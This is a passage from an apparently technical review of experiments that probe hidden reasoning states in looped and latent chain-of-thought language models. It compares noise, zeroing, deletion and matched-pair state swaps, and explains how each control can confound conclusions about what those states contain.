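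These timings limit what noise can show about intermediate solutions. If a model's output token is settled after one iteration, noise has little partial work to disturb. Huginn is the best candidate for this test, and adding noise at its fifth or tenth iteration would be more informative than adding any amount at the start.

### Fixed points with a cycle inside them

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues ran looped language models for 128 iterations on school mathematics problems. Huginn, Parcae and a looped version of the Llama model quickly approached a fixed point, but Ouro-1.4B kept drifting.

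They also looked inside the block, which consists of several layers, and found that each layer settled at a fixed point of its own. A two-layer example shows how this works. Let the first layer halve the state and the second add the input x, so that one iteration is

z → z/2 → z/2 + x.

With x = 8, the fixed point is 16. The first layer turns 16 into 8, and the second turns 8 back into 16, so the state alternates between the two values within each iteration but always ends at 16. Blayney and colleagues prove that if any block returns the state to where it began, each layer's output must also repeat from one iteration to the next. The cycles in the maze solver were different, because its state had changed after a complete iteration and took another to return.

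Geiping and colleagues found some tokens in Huginn whose state kept moving from one iteration to the next, either around an orbit or steadily in one direction. Blayney and colleagues found this in only about 0.02% of tokens, or 0.14% with the long introductory prompt that Geiping and colleagues used. But Blayney and colleagues' test would have missed small cycles. It counted a token as settled if at least 90% of its states had a cosine similarity of 0.95 or more with the final one, which allows them to differ by about 30% of their length. It would have counted the maze cycles that Anil and colleagues measured, at about 1.5%, as fixed points.

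Blayney and colleagues tested what makes a loop stable by training small versions of Parcae in which a single number, ρ, set how much of the old state each iteration carried over directly. ρ plays the same role as q in the averaging network. With ρ = 0.25, the models stayed stable far beyond the 16 iterations used in training. With ρ = 1, the state kept growing and the predictions got worse.

In a trained relative of Rec-OLMo, the corresponding factor was 0.52. If nothing else affected a disturbance, 16 iterations would multiply it by 0.52¹⁶, or about 0.00003. Noise 50 times the size of the state would shrink to less than 0.2% of the state's size, which is consistent with Rec-OLMo's insensitivity to noise at the start. This estimate covers only the linear part of the update, and the rest of the block could still amplify an error.

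### Starting from another token's state

Geiping and colleagues ran Huginn from several random starting states. For a given token, the state followed similar paths each time and ended in the same kind of pattern (a fixed point, an orbit or a drift). They interpret this as path independence, but they illustrate it with selected tokens and do not measure how often it holds.

Geiping and colleagues also started each token's run from the final state of the previous token, which amounts to swapping in a finished state from a neighbouring problem. The predictions then stopped changing one or two iterations sooner, on average, than from a random start. In the maze solvers, swapping in a finished state from another maze slowed the network down, probably because two random mazes share very little, while consecutive tokens share almost all their text. The time at which the predictions settled shows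 that the old state was useful, but not which of its contents helped.

### Interventions partway through the loop

A few experiments do disturb language models in the middle of a run. *Efficient Parallel Samplers for Recurrent-Depth Models* (2025) describes a faster way of generating text that deliberately mixes fresh noise into the state at every step:

z → (1 − β)z + β · noise.

The models had never trained with noise in their intermediate states. Reducing β over the steps worked better than keeping it constant, as one would expect if the model needs some low-noise iterations at the end to remove the earlier noise.

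*Beyond Depth Truncation* (Dau, Khuat and Nguyen, 2026) measured whether successive layers or iterations shrink a disturbance. Of the five configurations tested, two of which were ordinary transformers, only Huginn shrank it, and the rest amplified it. Training with a varying number of iterations did not change whether disturbances shrank or grew, so Huginn's stability probably doesn't come from that part of its training.

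A looped model that receives its prompt only once can resist targeted edits to its state. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid added or removed directions in the state that correspond to particular words. In Ouro, which has this design, they had to repeat an edit in every remaining iteration because each iteration tended to rebuild the original content. Ouro doesn't receive the prompt again, so it must have rebuilt the content from parts of the state that the edit had left alone. Large noise across the whole prompt leaves no such parts, which is why it can make the same design collapse.

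In Huginn, edits had an effect only within about two iterations. Edits made near the end worked as well alone as together with earlier ones. This fits a model that keeps recomputing its state from the prompt. The method could also explain this, since Wang and Reid found the edit directions with a linear approximation that becomes inaccurate over longer stretches of the loop.

The clearest swaps partway through a run come from a much smaller model. In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) trained looped transformers, without input injection, to follow a route. The prompt lists, in shuffled order, where each of 16 points leads, then gives a starting point and a number of steps. After a chosen iteration, the researchers replaced the vectors at the two positions that produce the answer with those from a donor prompt, and left the vectors holding the original prompt's list of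 links in place.

When the donor had the same links but a different starting point, the network usually finished the donor's route. Three of the five networks gave the donor's answer at least 97% of the time when the swap came after the second of eight iterations. A fourth reached 100% only when the swap came after the sixth. The fifth, which often failed even without a swap, gave the donor's answer 46–70% of the time.

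This looks as if the swapped vectors simply hold the point reached so far. A donor with different links tests that idea. Suppose both prompts start at 1 and ask for four steps, and the swap comes after two:

```
recipient's links    1 → 2 → 3 → 4 → 5
donor's links        1 → 4 → 2 → 5 → 3
```

The donor has reached 2. If the swapped vectors held only that point, the recipient would take its remaining two steps from 2 along its own links and answer 4. The donor's answer is 3, and the recipient's is 5. In the experiment, this kind of combined answer appeared at most 19% of the time in one network and at most 6% in the other four, where guessing would give about 6%.

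The vectors therefore determine the answer when the links match, but they do not encode the current point in a form that works with different links. They may also contain information about the donor's links, or encode the point in a way that can be interpreted only with those links.

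## Swapping hidden reasoning steps in language models

Some language models reason in hidden steps without looping a block. An ordinary model that reasons in writing turns each final hidden state into a word, which carries far less information, and takes the word as its next input. A method called Coconut leaves out the word and feeds the state back directly. If hₜ is the final layer's state at position t, and E(w) is the vector that normally stands for the word w, the next input is

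eₜ₊₁ = E(w) for a written step, eₜ₊₁ = hₜ for a hidden step.

A language model that feeds its hidden state back as input applies the same weights to its own output, as a looped network does. But it adds a new position at each step, whereas a looped network overwrites the state at each existing position. A model that takes six hidden steps therefore produces six vectors, and the answer can usually attend to all of them and to the question. If a researcher replaces the fifth vector, the first four are unchanged, so the model may still answer correctly by reading the same result elsewhere, without repairing anything.

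### Pairs of problems that differ in one result

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, tested what these vectors hold in a three-layer transformer that takes six hidden steps. They trained it with CODI, which teaches one network both to write out its working and to answer after hidden steps. CODI also brings the network's state just before the answer closer to the state it reaches with written working.

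Each problem has three inputs. The network has to compute an intermediate result s and then the answer, keeping only the remainder after division by 50:

s = x₁ · x₂ + 1, answer = s · x₃ + 1.

For the swaps, Liang and Pan chose pairs of problems with the same last input but different intermediate results. For example:

| | x₁, x₂, x₃ | s | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | 3, 4, 7 | 13 | 42 |
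| Donor | 5, 4, 7 | 21 | 48 |

If a hidden step holds s and the network uses it, replacing that step's state with the donor's should change the answer from 42 to 48. The table below shows the result of a swap at each position, including the marker just before the first hidden step. The last column comes from a separate test in which the answer position could read only the question and one other position.

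| Position | Swap changes the answer | Swap gives the donor's answer | Accuracy if the answer can read only this position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start marker | 98.7% | 90.1% | 4.9% |
| Step 1 | 97.5% | 80.1% | 87% |
| Step 2 | 91.0% | 71.5% | 97% |
| Step 5 | – | 0.5% | 47% |
| Step 6 | – | 0% | 28% |

Probes could read s at all six steps, yet swapping the fifth or sixth had almost no effect, partly because the network can normally get s from earlier steps. When the network has only the fifth step to use, it still reaches 47% accuracy (last column), so a swap that has no effect doesn't show that the state is empty.

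The start marker has the opposite pattern. Swapping it nearly always changes the answer, but the marker alone supports almost no correct answers. Most of its effect must come through the later hidden steps, which the network computes from it.

Matched pairs give stronger evidence than arbitrary donors because the expected new answer is known in advance. Accuracy can fall for many reasons, including simple damage, but a damaged network would give the donor's answer only about 2% of the time if its answers were spread evenly over the 50 possibilities. Swapping the first step changed 97.5% of answers but produced the donor's answer in only 80.1% of pairs. The remaining 17% or so ended with an answer that belonged to neither problem, which shows how much damage the swap did.

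An arbitrary donor would make such results harder to interpret. Suppose the donor's last input were 9 instead of 7. The donor's own answer would be 40, but a recipient with s = 21 swapped in and its own last input unchanged would still output 48. A researcher who checked only for the recipient's original answer and the donor's answer would count 48 as a broken run, even though the network had used the swapped result as expected.

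The matched swaps alone don't show whether the hidden steps hold s or already hold the final answer. Liang and Pan tested this by changing x₃ and then restoring states from the original run. Restoring the hidden steps never brought back the original answer, while restoring the state at the answer position after the second layer always did. The hidden steps therefore supply s, and the network combines it with x₃ only at the end.

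A copy of x₁ and x₂ could also produce the swap results. Pairs such as 3, 4, 7 and 4, 3, 7 would help separate these explanations, because their inputs differ but s is 13 in both. If the network uses only s, swapping between them should change nothing.

These results come from problems with one intermediate result. On problems with four or more operations, Liang and Pan could usually read only the last one or two intermediate results from the hidden steps. When the problems used remainders after division by a prime number such as 41, instead of 50, they could read none, and accuracy was much lower. They attribute the difference to how much earlier information the network can discard. Multiplying by 10 leaves only five possible remainders after division by 50, so most of what came before no longer matters. With a prime number, multiplying by any of the allowed inputs loses no information,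 so the network has to keep track of the whole chain.

### Following a search through the hidden steps

In *Not All Thinking Is Created Equal*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) used matched pairs to test when information enters the hidden steps. Each problem lists the links in a graph, and the network must identify which of two candidate points can be reached from a given start. They trained small four-layer networks on routes of three to six links and tested them on routes of up to twelve.

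In the network with the clearest results, the answer stage could read only the six hidden states, not the question. Its training included no intermediate steps. Cheng and Zhang compared it with a network whose answer stage could still read the question, and with one that received six identical filler tokens instead of its own hidden states.

To make a donor, they exchanged the destinations of two links at a chosen depth. Here is a shortened example with the exchange at the third link, where the question is whether r leads to A or B:

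```
recipient's links    r → a → b → c → A      s → e → f → g → B
donor's links        r → a → b → g → B      s → e → f → c → A
```

The correct answer changes from A to B, but every point keeps the same number of incoming and outgoing links. Some networks guessed the answer from how many links led to each candidate, and that shortcut cannot distinguish the two graphs.

Cheng and Zhang then replaced one hidden state in the recipient's run with the donor's state from the same step. They kept the recipient's question and earlier states, and let the network recompute the later ones. Suppose the state marks how far the search has got. If the donor's search had reached only b, the recipient's links would lead on to c and A, and the answer would stay the same. Once the donor's search had reached g, the recipient's links would lead to B, and the answer would change.

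The transplants behaved this way in the network that answered from its hidden states alone. They could redirect the answer from early steps onwards when the graphs differed near the start, but only from later steps when the graphs differed further along. If the states held nothing relevant until the final answer appeared, the step at which transplants began to work would not depend on where the graphs differed.

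Because there are only two candidate answers, a disrupted network that guessed would choose the donor's answer half the time. Damage alone could therefore raise the rate of donor answers by up to 50 percentage points. For routes of eight links that differed at the fourth link, the rise peaked at 69.9 points, which is above that limit.

Cheng and Zhang describe the process as a "soft" loop that can advance several links at once, rather than exactly one per hidden step. The network could follow routes longer than its six hidden states, and its accuracy hardly changed when they gave it five or seven states instead.

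The pattern was weaker in the network whose answer stage could still read the question, and absent in the network with filler tokens. A network that can read the question directly has another way to answer it, much as a looped network does with input injection. The clearest evidence that hidden steps hold a partial solution therefore comes from a network that can answer only by using those steps.

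### How zeros can break a network that stores nothing

Many experiments replace a hidden step with zeros rather than a donor's state. For example, Li, Bai and colleagues (*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, 2026) zeroed one hidden step at a time in models trained with Coconut and CODI. On school mathematics problems, this changed 10–20% of answers or more in several models, depending on the step. On questions about everyday knowledge, it mostly changed fewer than 10%. Li and colleagues treat these rates as a measure of how much the answer depends on each step.

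The trouble is that zeroing does two things at once. It removes the state's content, and it gives the network an input that it has probably never received. A toy network shows how the second effect can look like the first. Its state z always has length 1 during training, and its answer to a question x is

answer = x · ‖z‖.

The correct answer is x, and the direction of z doesn't affect the output. Replacing z with a random vector of length 1, or with the state from another question, leaves the answer unchanged, but replacing it with zeros makes every answer 0. A researcher who tried only zeros would conclude that z held the solution, although it holds no information about x.

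Real language models have a similar weakness. They typically rescale each vector to a standard size before a layer uses it, but a vector of zeros stays zero when rescaled, so the next layer receives an input very different from those in training. Some networks, including the best maze solver, still work well after zeroing. When a network fails, the unfamiliar input may be the cause, so the failure is weak evidence about what the state contained.

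### The same ordering, two opposite conclusions

Two studies of larger models disagree about how to interpret such a collapse. In *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Switch, an 8-billion-parameter model that solves mathematics problems mostly in writing but can change to hidden steps and back. They replaced all of its hidden states with zeros or with random vectors of equal size, or skipped the hidden steps. They conclude that these steps perform "causally important computation".

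*The Weight of Silence* (Kshirsagar, 2026) studies a 14-billion-parameter chess model that takes four hidden steps, writes a short analysis and names a move. Kshirsagar made similar changes and also tried a single vector averaged over 30 other boards. The damage followed the same order as in Switch, but Kshirsagar concludes that the model does not use the content of its hidden steps.

The Switch figures in the table cover only problems that the model normally solved with the help of hidden steps, so the undisturbed score on Switch is 100% by definition. The chess figures are the share of moves that were legal on 1,000 positions.

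| Hidden steps | Switch, correct answers | Chess, legal moves |
|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | 100% | 56.7% |
| One averaged vector | Not tested | 56.5% |
| Random vectors of equal size | 90.5% | 55.5% |
| Removed | 81.0% | 54.7% |
| Zeros | 33.3% | 11.3% |

Like the noise added to looped language models, a random vector is almost at right angles to the original hidden state, so it keeps little except the state's size. If the model still solves 90.5% of the problems with such vectors, it needs the state's specific content for at most a small share of them. Yang and colleagues argue that the hidden state cannot be just any vector, because zeros do much more damage than noise, but this comparison suggests the opposite.

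Even the loss of 9.5 points may overstate the effect. The subset contains only problems that the model normally gets right, so a changed answer can only lower the score. Across all the problems tested, skipping the hidden steps changed 26% of answers, but accuracy was still 70%, and with random vectors it was 72%. The model's ordinary score on the full benchmark in the same training run was 72.6%, so some of the changes probably turned wrong answers into right ones.

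The subset may also have been very small. Yang and colleagues do not state its size, but all three scores match whole numbers of correct answers out of 21, or out of a multiple of 21. If there were 21 problems, the model would have answered two fewer correctly with noise and four fewer with skipping, which is too small a difference to say that one did more harm than the other.

Yang and colleagues also decoded the first hidden step into words, some of which fit the problem, such as "angle" for a trigonometry question. But the model may not use the information that can be decoded. Yang and colleagues caution against treating these words as a faithful record of the reasoning.

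### Is the content unused in the chess model?

Kshirsagar's conclusion has better support. The averaged vector carries no information about the current board, yet it lowered the share of legal moves by only 0.2 points. Noise lowered it by 1.2 points, which could easily be chance. The original hidden states also differed little between boards, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.99, so the model took nearly the same four steps whatever the position.

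Most of the damage from zeros was to the form of the output. With zeros, only 19% of the responses followed the required format and contained a readable move, compared with 100% normally. Among those, the share of legal moves was

11.3 / 19.0 ≈ 59%,

which is about the normal rate. The positions that still produced readable responses may have been easier than average, but the figures suggest that zeros mainly stopped the model from producing a usable response, not from finding a legal move.

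Another of Kshirsagar's tests shows the same problem without zeros. Removing the four steps also shortens the text, so Kshirsagar filled the gap with a padding token, which is normally used only to make texts equally long. Legal moves fell to 46.1%, compared with 54.7% when the steps were removed without padding. The model had always ignored this token during training but now had to process it. Among readable responses, the share of legal moves again stayed close to normal, at about 55%.

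Removing the steps without putting padding in their place lowered the score by 2.0 points, a small but probably real drop. The move changed from legal to illegal on 44 boards and from illegal to legal on 24. The extra positions may therefore help a little even though their content does not, perhaps by giving the model more computation before it starts to write.

The finding comes from one training run and applies more to whether moves are legal than to whether they are good. Even without intervention, the model matched a strong chess program's preferred move only about 10% of the time, so an intervention had little skill to remove. The model also wrote out part of its analysis after the hidden steps and could still read the board, so it had little need to store anything in the four hidden vectors. Liang and Pan's network lacked these alternatives, and its accuracy fell to 3.8% when its answer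 position could read only the question.

### Controls that separate content from disruption

No single replacement settles whether a model uses the content of its hidden steps, because each one changes something else as well:

- **Equal-sized noise** keeps the size of the state but usually gives it a direction that no real state has.
- **A constant state** can be as familiar as a real one, and removes everything specific to the problem.
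- **Another instance's state** is a real state with the wrong content.
- **Deletion** avoids strange inputs, but also removes the computation at those positions and shortens the text.

*CALR* (Wei, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports all four controls for two existing systems, RoT and DLR, that solve school mathematics problems. Both learn their hidden steps from images of written-out solutions. The steps are continuous vectors in RoT and codes from a fixed set in DLR. The table shows each system's accuracy when the answer stage receives the same question but different hidden steps.

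| Hidden steps | RoT | DLR |
|---|---|---|
| Its own | 43% | 53% |
| Another problem's | 42% | About 53% |
| Constant | 43% | About 53% |
| Equal-sized noise | 1% | 52% |
| Deleted | 1% | 51% |

RoT does just as well with hidden reasoning steps from a different problem. It needs vectors of a familiar kind in those positions but doesn't use what they contain about the problem. The last two tests alone would have suggested that it depends completely on its hidden reasoning. Equal-sized noise is therefore not always a fair test of content. If noise does no harm, the model probably doesn't need the content, but harm may only mean that the vectors are unfamiliar.

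DLR's answers depend little on its hidden steps, although Wei and colleagues could decode intermediate results from them. When the researchers blocked the answer stage's access to the question but left the hidden steps in place, accuracy fell to 1%.

Wei and colleagues then trained their own model, CALR, so that its answers would depend on its hidden steps. During training, a separate reader has to produce the answer from these steps without seeing the question. Replacing the steps with another problem's reduced CALR's accuracy from 64.3% to 1.4%, even though it could still read the right question. The same base model reached 26.2% when trained to answer without hidden steps, so the wrong steps kept CALR from using the question as well as depriving it of help. Decoding the steps also recovered 74% of the current problem's intermediate values, compared with 7% of another problem's.

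This is much better evidence that the states hold content than a collapse after zeroing, because the model itself produces the swapped states. But the donor states came from arbitrary problems, so the fall in accuracy does not show which part of the content mattered. Matched pairs like those of Liang and Pan could show whether changing one intermediate value changes the answer to match.

Neither Yang and colleagues nor Kshirsagar swapped in hidden states from another problem. In the chess model, such a swap would probably change little, since the states are almost identical from board to board. The result for Switch is harder to predict, because a model might ignore a random vector and work from the question, yet use a normal-looking state that contains a wrong result. Something similar happened with the Hierarchical Reasoning Model on mazes, where a fast state from another problem did far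 more damage than a blank one. Giving Switch hidden states from a problem that differs in a single intermediate value would test this. If its answers changed to match that problem's, the hidden steps would be supplying content that the model uses, even though it can usually manage without it.
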